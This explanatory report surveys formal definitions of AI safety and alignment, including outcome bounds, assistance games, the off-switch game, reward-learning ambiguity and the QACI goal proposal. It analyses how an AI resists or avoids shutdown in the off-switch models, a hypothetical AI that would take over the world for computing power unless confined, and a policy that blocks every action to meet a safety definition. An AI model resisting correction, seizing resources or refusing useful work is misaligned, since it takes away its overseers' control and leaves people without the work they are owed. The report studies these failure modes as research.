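# Formal definitions of AI safety: aligned goals and probability bounds on outcomes

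## What a formal definition of safety must state

A formal definition of AI safety is a mathematical condition that an AI system either meets or fails. Researchers who work on such definitions mostly favour one of two kinds. Some define a system as safe if it pursues what people want, and others if the probability of a stated disaster stays below a stated number. The first property, which concerns goals, is usually called "alignment", and the second, which concerns results, is usually called "safety", but usage is loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and warns in the same glossary that other authors' definitions are not equivalent.

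Two informal definitions show what a formal one must add. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals and deployment. Nobody could test a system against this definition, because it doesn't specify a particular harm, a period or a tolerable probability. Read literally, it would make every system unsafe, since every system has some chance of harming someone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* is a little more definite. It specifies the harm as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and calls for research that could reduce the risk to "extremely low levels". But it doesn't specify how low, over what period or by whose estimate.

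### Policies, world models and specifications

An AI system that runs a power grid follows a *policy*, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns the next action, or probabilities over actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) represents the policy as a function π from these histories to probability distributions over actions.

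A *world model* m gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state of the world and each action, such as a 2% chance that a transmission line fails under a given load. Often engineers can justify only a range, such as 1% to 4%. The model then returns the set of all distributions that fit the range, called a *credal set*. Given a starting state, π and m together determine the probability of every possible course of events. With a credal set, they determine only a range for each probability, and a cautious engineer uses the worst case in that range.

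A *utility function* U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that people prefer. A *safety specification* gives a policy in a particular world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a city never loses power. A *verifier* is the procedure that computes or estimates that number. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on the upper limit because a system can then satisfy the specification completely and has no incentive to do more, whereas a system that maximises an unbounded utility function never reaches that point.

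A definition must also state the *horizon* T, the period over which the guarantee has to hold. Suppose an engineer proves that a policy meets its specification for n steps, and that the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we should then expect the policy to meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls from 99% after ten steps to about 37% after a thousand.

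All of this helps engineers with verification ("did I build the system right?") but not with validation ("did I build the right system?"), a distinction that Casper and colleagues make. A proof that the grid controller keeps voltage within certain limits is verification, and it doesn't show whether those limits protect anybody.

### The two families in symbols

Write P for the probabilities that the policy and the world model determine, and E for the average under those probabilities. The two kinds of definition are then:

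*Goal alignment:* π maximises E[U], where U represents human preferences.

*Outcome bound:* P(B happens within T) ≤ δ, where B is a defined bad event.

Both are short because the letters hide nearly all of the content.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (U. Großmann, 2026) distinguishes three difficulties in aligning an AI system with what people want. First, someone must decide what the system should serve, since people disagree with one another and a single person's instructions, interests and values can diverge. Second, someone must find out what people want, and behaviour is only partial evidence of it. Third, preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. The choice of whose goals to serve would matter even if every other problem were solved. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an artificial general intelligence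 (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) that is aligned with human goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because some humans have catastrophic goals.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) shows what it takes to define U in full. It considers an agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates, and calls the agent aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, with later welfare discounted by a factor γ per step. Welfare at each step is a kind of average of everyone's utility, determined by a parameter q. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average, and at q = −∞ it is the utility of the worst-off person. Mathematical constraints narrow the choice of q, but the final choice is an ethical one. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also have to assume that each person can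 rank all outcomes consistently, that the population and its preferences don't change, and that people can observe and judge entire states of society. They concede that the assumption of fixed preferences can be challenged.

Since no real system would hit the maximum exactly, Berdoz and Wattenhofer relax the definition and call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected welfare is within ε of the best achievable. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not the chance of a disaster. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists whenever the world model is accurate enough, but the required accuracy is very high. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of one tenth of the whole range of possible welfare, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and reality, which is zero for identical distributions, must stay below about 10⁻¹¹.

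That theorem gives a *sufficient* condition: if the model is that accurate, an aligned policy exists. It doesn't show that such accuracy is *necessary*, so an aligned policy may also exist when the model is less accurate. Sufficient and necessary conditions are easy to confuse in definitions of safety too, and much of the debate over the two families is about whether alignment is sufficient for avoiding disaster, necessary for it, or neither.

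Definitions also differ on whose expectation E denotes. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls an AI A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, still counts as aligned, because the definition concerns the AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability. In terms of expected utility, the AI maximises E[U] by its own estimate of the world and of U. Berdoz and Wattenhofer take the expectation over what would actually happen, so an agent with good intentions and bad forecasts fails their test. Christiano's definition is easier to satisfy and guarantees less. He also admits that it is imprecise, because nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic.

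An outcome bound avoids some of these questions but raises others. Its author must choose B, and "more than a thousand deaths" is far easier to count than "harm". The author must also decide whether B includes disasters that would have happened anyway. If it does, a harmless system can fail the test because of a war it had no part in. If it does not, someone has to model the world without the system as well. P must come from a world model or a person's judgement, and the guarantee is no more reliable than its source. Großmann raises this objection to guarantees of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which remain conditional on the chosen model and specification. The author must also set T and δ, and choosing δ means judging how much risk other people should bear.

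### A well-meaning disaster and a useless success

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power outage. Nothing is wrong with the agent's goals. The paper classifies this as a "mistake" and reserves "misalignment" for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The agent is aligned by Christiano's definition, but if B is a blackout, the agent may still violate any reasonable bound on the probability of B.

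*A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an instance. The example fits only loosely because flight-control software has no goals in the sense Christiano had in mind, but the crashes show that a system can generally serve its makers' purpose and still kill people.

For the opposite case, return to the government. Having conceded that their aligned policy needs an unrealistically good world model, Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker property, which they call safety. A safe policy takes only actions after which some policy could still achieve at least a minimum level ω of expected welfare, and this must hold with high probability. Their method takes any existing policy, estimates the value of each action and deletes the actions that fail to clear a bar. The worse the world model, the higher the bar.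 With a poor enough model no action clears it, and the policy refuses to do anything. It still counts as safe, because the definition restricts only the actions that a policy might take, and this one takes none. It is plainly not aligned, since almost any sensible tax policy would serve people better. (Whether doing nothing is really harmless depends on the job. A tax authority that freezes leaves last year's rates in place, while a grid controller that freezes may black out a city.)

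Goal alignment in Christiano's sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for a probability bound on outcomes. Proving that either guarantee implies the other requires additional assumptions about U and the world model.

It is less clear how wide the gap is in practice. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because no adversary is involved and ordinary precautions such as testing and staged deployment work well against accidents. That view is reasonable for a single grid controller, but less reassuring for what they call structural risks, where many people and systems interact and no one agent is at fault. They treat those risks as outside the scope of their paper, while Großmann expects a large share of future harm to come from them.

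### Soares's definition, and his case against "safety"

In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, published a numerical outcome bound in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* He counts an AGI as safe when the probability that its deployment kills over a billion people is at most 50%. He took the standard from Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, whom *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* quotes as saying he would accept those odds from a powerful AGI that carried out some "pivotal superhuman engineering task".

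In the notation above, B is more than a billion deaths and δ is one half. Soares gives no time horizon, and P appears to be the informed judgement of whoever is assessing the system. He does not ask for a proof, and he doubts that anyone will be able to prove much about such systems. He also says that proofs were never a key part of MIRI's strategy.

It is strange to call a 50% chance of a billion deaths safe, and at least one reader asked whether Soares would really release such a system. He accepts those odds partly because he expects humanity, on its current course, to destroy itself with misaligned AGI, and a 50% chance would be an enormous improvement on that. Someone who put the risk of that outcome at 5% would have no reason to accept his δ.

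The other part is an analogy with probabilistic circuits, which give the right answer only some of the time. If a circuit is right 51% of the time, one can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer, which after 50,000 independent runs is wrong less than one time in ten thousand. Soares thinks AGI is similar, in that most of the difficulty lies in reaching even odds, and a group that managed it could probably push the risk much lower. But majority voting works because the runs are independent and a wrong answer does no harm, whereas a deployment that kills a billion people leaves no chance to try again. Soares's argument therefore depends on the claim that anyone who reaches 50% must already understand most of the alignment problem, which may be true but isn't supported by the analogy.

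Soares's 50% standard also requires the AGI to be useful. As he observed in 2022, people could already build AI systems that would not destroy the world. He wants a system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", the time during which some other group might build an AGI that kills everyone. Without this requirement, he says, a developer who met the 50% standard would probably have done so by keeping the AGI too weak to be useful. The requirement also rules out the policy that refuses every action.

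Even so, Soares does not want to call the goal "safety". He says he cares about alignment, and that calling him an AI safety researcher mistakes part of the problem for the whole. The word leads people to think that a safe but useless AGI would be a victory, or that nobody should ever take a risk. Ordinary engineering does not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and Soares aims to use AI to bring about a very good long-term future, eventually with the help of superintelligent systems. He would drop the label if it causes researchers to swap that hard problem for an easier one.

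Safety engineers have made nearly the reverse complaint. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), talk of alignment confuses a system's requirements with its safety properties, which has let developers treat a system as safe merely because it does what they intended. The power-grid agent shows why this matters. Other critics object to the form of Soares's definition. One reader replied that safety is an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment, and that a single system that happens not to destroy the world does not amount to safety. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, avoids such a minimal definition because he wants to describe a fuller solution.

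Soares is right that a bound on harm is of little use if a system can meet it by doing nothing. We can keep the bound and fix this problem by making the condition also require the useful task, as Soares does.

This report covers proposals that replace one of the letters with something definite. Assistance games leave U uncertain and have the system learn it from people, while a rival approach defines U as what people would want after reflection. Results on slightly wrong goals show how much harm an error in U can cause. Quantilizers are meant to reduce that harm, without defining it, by limiting how hard a system optimises. Among outcome bounds, Guaranteed Safe AI requires a proof relative to an explicit world model, and Bayesian bounds replace the single model with many weighted hypotheses. A third kind of bound defines B physically, as leaving the conditions in which humans can live. Regulators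 and companies have proposed values for δ. Impossibility theorems limit what anyone can prove about either family. The report omits definitions that require only avoiding unintended harm, because they contain nothing to prove or refute.

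## Assistance games: serving preferences the system does not know

Goal alignment requires a utility function U that represents what people want, but nobody knows how to write one down. An engineer who guesses will probably leave something out, and theorems on incomplete objectives show how harmful an omission can be. In an *assistance game*, the AI system doesn't know U and has to learn about it from people while helping them, so the engineer doesn't have to guess. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard definition.

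The game has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" covers any AI system. Before play begins, a parameter θ, which encodes the human's preferences, is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human observes θ. At each step both players observe the state s of the world and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which the robot does not observe. (A reward function is a utility function broken into steps.) Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. The robot starts from the known distribution and updates it to a posterior b as it watches the human act. It therefore maximises E[U], where the expectation is over possible versions of U as well as possible events. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only b and the current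 state.

In an assistance game, a robot's objective is always its owner's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes as it learns. Learning that its owner wants coffee in the morning doesn't give the robot a goal of drinking coffee itself.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that she acts as well as she can on her own. In an assistance game she can often do better by teaching the robot. In one example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items of office supplies, and a robot that has watched her then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, on her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior knowledge of her preferences would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth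 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, calls systems designed on this principle "provably beneficial". The proof is that the robot's payoff is the human's reward, so any robot policy that maximises the robot's expected payoff also maximises the human's expected reward. This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The human must have a fixed reward function and act on it in the way the robot's model of her predicts. The prior over θ must be accurate, or at least not exclude the true value. The robot must be able to compute the best policy. Achieving the best pair of policies also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a real system could not count on. Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average outcome and puts no limit on the probability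 of any particular harm.

### The off-switch game

Almost any fixed goal gives an AI system a reason to keep itself running. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows what the action is worth to her, either lets it proceed or switches it off.

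Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A faultless human blocks the action exactly when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

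A real person may make the wrong decision. If this happens with probability e whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of deferring is 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | What the robot does | Chance of the −20 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 | defers | 0% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4 | defers | 4% |
| 40% | 3.2 | 4 | acts | 20% |

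The robot stops deferring once the human's error rate passes one third. At a 40% error rate, deferring would carry an 8% chance of the −20 outcome, and acting carries a 20% chance. Acting still maximises expected utility, because two thirds of the expected loss from human error comes from blocking good actions. But if an outcome bound defines B as the −20 outcome and sets δ to 10%, acting violates the bound even though it is the better-aligned policy, while deferring meets it.

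Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a gentler model of error, in which people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to arbitrary patterns of error. In each case, whether the system should let a person switch it off depends on how well that person makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

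Whether the robot defers depends on its own confidence as well as the human's reliability. If it has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is good, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and deferring has 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to people who err less than 2% of the time. If the 99% is accurate, this is the right policy. But if it comes from a bad prior and the true figure is still 80%, the robot will act even when the human errs only 5% of the time, although acting then has a true expected value of 4 and deferring has 7.4. Ryan Carey raised roughly this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where the system's model of the reward can itself be mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his point: a system with a wrong prior about human values or human rationality can go on resisting correction within the framework that was supposed to prevent it.

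Designers can't fix this by making the robot permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more as the number of possible actions grows. They point out that the human is the only source of information in their game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

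*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In this version, under optimal play, the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, because she has less information. This seems to be the most serious limit on the original result. The AI's incentive to defer is only as strong as the human's advantage in judging the action, and that advantage will shrink as AI systems come to know more than the people who oversee them. More deference is also not always safer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) gives the example of an AI that runs a city's power grid and lets one person decide to shut it down, which could kill people.

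### Two reward functions, one behaviour

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind assistance games. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

A commuter can walk to work, which is always worth 4 to her, or take a train that is late half the time. She takes the train every day. A punctual train might be worth 10 to her and a late one 0, or, if she likes reading on the platform, a punctual train might be worth 0 and a late one 10. Either way the train is worth 5 on average, so a perfectly rational person would take it every day, and an assistant cannot learn which reward function is hers by watching her. This doesn't matter while the trains stay as they are. But if the railway fixes its delays, the train becomes worth 10 under the first reward function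 and 0 under the second. An assistant that wrongly assumes the second will have her walk, which is worth 4 to her, instead of taking a train worth 10.

Andrew Ng and Russell noted the extreme case in 2000. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined when data are unlimited and the learner knows how the person chooses. One kind of ambiguity appears in the commuter example, where the rewards of particular outcomes can change while each action's average reward stays the same. Another is "potential shaping", which assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole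 sequence of moves, the additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the assistant works in the environment where it learned, since every reward function that fits the data then recommends the same optimal behaviour. It is not harmless elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can assign any average value at all to those actions. (The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as the commuter's do.)

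*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the earlier assumption that the person is rational, or irrational in a known way. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so our commuter who takes the train may hate trains and reliably choose whatever she likes least.

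An observer who relies on simplicity alone can't tell what a person wants from its opposite. The usual formal measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a planner p and a reward function R explain a person's behaviour, then so do p and R with their signs reversed, and the reversal adds almost nothing to that length. The simplest explanations include one where the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does, and one where she values nothing and acts as she does anyway. An accurate account of human biases is probably much longer, because it would have to record details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. The argument is convincing, although this last step is a conjecture and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming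 language.

Small modelling errors can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that the inference is highly sensitive to many plausible mistakes about how people choose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the error in the learned reward is not guaranteed to be small even if an assumption about how the world responds to actions, or how heavily a person discounts the future, is only slightly wrong.

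### Replies

The assistant could ask the commuter whether she prefers punctual trains. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, people's comparisons between short stretches of events determine the reward for everything that can happen. The result assumes that people make random errors in a specific pattern. They make more errors when two options are close in value, so the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is.

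Another reply is that an assistant can influence what it observes instead of only watching. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a system can learn the shared reward efficiently when its own behaviour has a large effect on what happens next, because it can then create many different situations and see how its partner responds.

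The human can also choose actions that reveal her goal, but the robot may misread them if it doesn't expect this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. The person places the next block, which must go at the side for shape A but can go at the side or on top for shape B. She wants A and puts the block at the side, but the robot starts out 75% confident that she wants B. If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, it gives her move a probability of one under A and one half under B. Its probability for A then rises only from 25% to 40%, and it finishes shape B. A block on top would also have indicated B, so she has no move that can stop it. If the robot instead expects her to teach it, it infers that she would have put the block on top if she wanted B, and it switches to A. The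 paper proves that for one class of games, a single round of this reasoning reveals the goal in one step. This reasoning requires a stronger assumption about the human, but the paper argues that such a robot responds better to people even when the assumption is inaccurate.

None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because questions and lessons are behaviour too, and a planner with its sign reversed explains them equally well. They propose adding what they call *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since we regularly agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. This is probably right, and needing these assumptions is no great obstacle to building a useful assistant. But it makes a "provably beneficial" system depend on premises about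 human nature that its designers supply and that the system could never check by observation. Behaviour is also evidence only of what people want now, and some philosophers would rather define values by what people would want after reflection.

Some researchers avoid inferring the user's goal altogether. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, so that its user can concentrate on the important design decisions.

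### What experiments have tested

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a human build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. Each correct change to a block scores +1 and each incorrect one −1. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. In the paper's method, also called AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates the blueprint and the human's next move, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those estimates to plan.

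With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its outputs. They did not run a full comparison with that method because it didn't fit the game easily.

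This is good evidence that assistance games can produce helpful assistants at scale, but weak evidence about safety, since the game had no off switch and every participant had a blueprint of her own preferences on the screen. One finding bears on the off-switch theorems, which assume that people are rational, or rational with random noise. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of human behaviour, and the models based on either assumption produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

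Work in 2026 has moved to language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that lists several guesses about what the user means, simulates her answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the time she needs to answer. On household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when its prompt included examples from other users, and about 50% without them. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked five times as many. The new assistant asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models sought fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort, which is worrying if uncertainty is supposed to keep systems deferential.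 However, language models simulated all the users in these experiments. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also uses a simulated user, and trains a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to uncover hidden wishes before an unknown time limit.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game many times and must learn to understand each other. Its algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve a huge class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. The guarantee needs two generous assumptions. The assistant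 sees the reward after every round, which the original game does not allow, and preferences may change from round to round but not in response to anything the assistant does. The theorem therefore does not cover Großmann's worry that AI systems alter what people want. The paper also proves that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier play.

### More than one person

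An assistance game has one human, but most important decisions affect many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people with different reward functions. Impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply. For example, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that with three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that doesn't simply follow one person's preferences will sometimes let people gain by misreporting theirs.

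If a robot adds up several people's utilities, they can have a reason to mislead it, even when it has only two options. Suppose it must choose between a park and a car park for three residents. Ann would gain 6 from the park, and Bob and Carl would each gain 2 from the car park, so the robot chooses the park, by 6 to 4. If Bob can persuade it that he would gain 5, it chooses the car park, by 7 to 6. Bob can therefore gain by distorting the behaviour the robot is supposed to learn from, whereas the single human in the original game never gains by deceiving the robot. Fickinger and colleagues examine a partial remedy, in which people first reveal their preferences through choices that have real consequences for them. Bob can then exaggerate only by choosing things he likes less, so he has less reason to do it.

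Honesty would not be enough either. If we halve every number in Ann's utility function, she makes the same choices, so her behaviour can't show which version is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this ambiguity unproblematic for one person. With three people it changes the outcome, because Ann's 6 becomes a 3 and the car park wins by 4 to 3. The robot can't learn how to weigh Ann's gains against Bob's and Carl's by watching them, so someone has to choose. Berdoz and Wattenhofer likewise had to choose a value of q for their measure of social welfare.

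## Goals defined as what people would want after reflection

What a person wants now may rest on a mistake, so some researchers have tried to define U by what people would want after long and careful reflection. Such a definition fixes the goal without revealing what it is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. The AI system has to work out what the goal is, or at least guess it well.

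### Extrapolated volition and indirect normativity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on the *volition* of humankind, meaning what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured together for longer. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

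The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Yudkowsky describes three things that weaken a wish: *spread* (the extrapolation is unpredictable), *muddle* (the wish contradicts itself) and *distance* (the person today would struggle to understand it). A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that may not justify filling people's lives with it now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

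Yudkowsky gives no formula for any of this. He calls the step from a brain to its volition "something complicated", and expects an AI to learn it. He also declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a description of a pleasant future with an "initial dynamic", a first procedure just good enough for asking humanity what should replace it. He kept the idea of an initial dynamic, but now treated the rules about agreement as only part of the description of a pleasant future.

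Paul Christiano proposed a definite procedure for the missing step. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises it, the procedure starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a specified environment in which that brain reflects for centuries, and U is whatever utility function the brain settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs to predict how it would end. *Indirect decision theory*, a later and shorter version by Christiano, defines U(w) as how good he would judge an outcome w to be after idealised reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) called his goal the first precise one he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think it adequately solved the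 problem of controlling AI.

### QACI step by step

Christiano's definition needs a mathematical model of a brain, which nobody has. QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", tries to avoid this need by referring to a real person instead. Leake and Persson, at the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023). Leake explains the reasoning in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*.

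Before anyone launches the AI, a user generates a random file of several gigabytes and reads it. If it had contained a question, she would have spent about a week writing an answer. It contains noise, so she does nothing. The AI's goal depends on what she would have written.

The definition must first locate the file in a mathematical model of the world. Let ω be the complete state of the world at one moment and b the file. A program f splits ω into the file and everything else, called τ. A second program g puts a world back together from τ and any file b′ of the same length. The two must satisfy

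f(ω) = (b, τ), and f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′.

Suppose the world is the string 0110101110 and the file is 1011, the fifth to eighth digits. The natural f reads those four digits, and g overwrites them. A program with 1011 written into it would meet the first condition but fail the second. Another program reads the first four digits, 0110, and flips three of them to get 1011. It meets both conditions, but any question that its partner g inserts is scrambled. It also has to store the list of digits to flip, and for a random file that list is as long as the file. Leake and Persson give simpler programs more weight, so when the file is several gigabytes, programs that store such a list get almost no weight. They also favour programs that run quickly, and altered worlds that share most of their past with the original.

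The definition covers every universe that a computer could simulate, without specifying which one is ours. Two more large files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia, help to identify our universe. One must exist before the question file, and the other must appear after it.

Once f and g have located the file, g(q′, τ) is the world in which the file contained the question q′ instead of noise. The next step is to find the user's answer in that world's future. Some strings, such as a row of zeros, would turn up everywhere, so a genuine answer has to begin with a cryptographic hash, a long code that is calculated from the answer and the question together and would hardly ever occur by chance. Only the matches closest in time to the question count, which is meant to stop a later AI from filling the future with forged answers.

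The first question asks for a good scoring of actions. A week is not long enough to settle moral philosophy, but the user writes her answer as a mathematical expression, and that expression can put a new question to QACI. She can therefore pass notes to another copy of herself, who has a fresh week. Many copies can work in parallel, so that if a truck hits one of them the next can rely on the others. Eventually one returns a function u that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the AI's goal is the weighted average over all the places where the search succeeds:

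Score(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + …

Score serves the same purpose as U, but it ranks actions instead of outcomes. The AI returns the one action it expects to score highest, such as a command to run on a computer, and then halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a second, better AI.

An AI that could question its user directly might manipulate her into giving convenient answers. QACI prevents this because her week is over before the AI starts. But the AI's only goal is to find a high-scoring action. Leake accepts that, if it could, it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power, and so requires people to confine it. Even a perfectly defined goal would therefore need a separate guarantee about what the AI does while pursuing it.

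### The wrong file, the wrong person, the wrong conclusion

An earlier outline, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledges that a program that extracts the file from one world will return "garbage" from nearly all others. The hope is that the correct cases will form a signal stronger than the noise.

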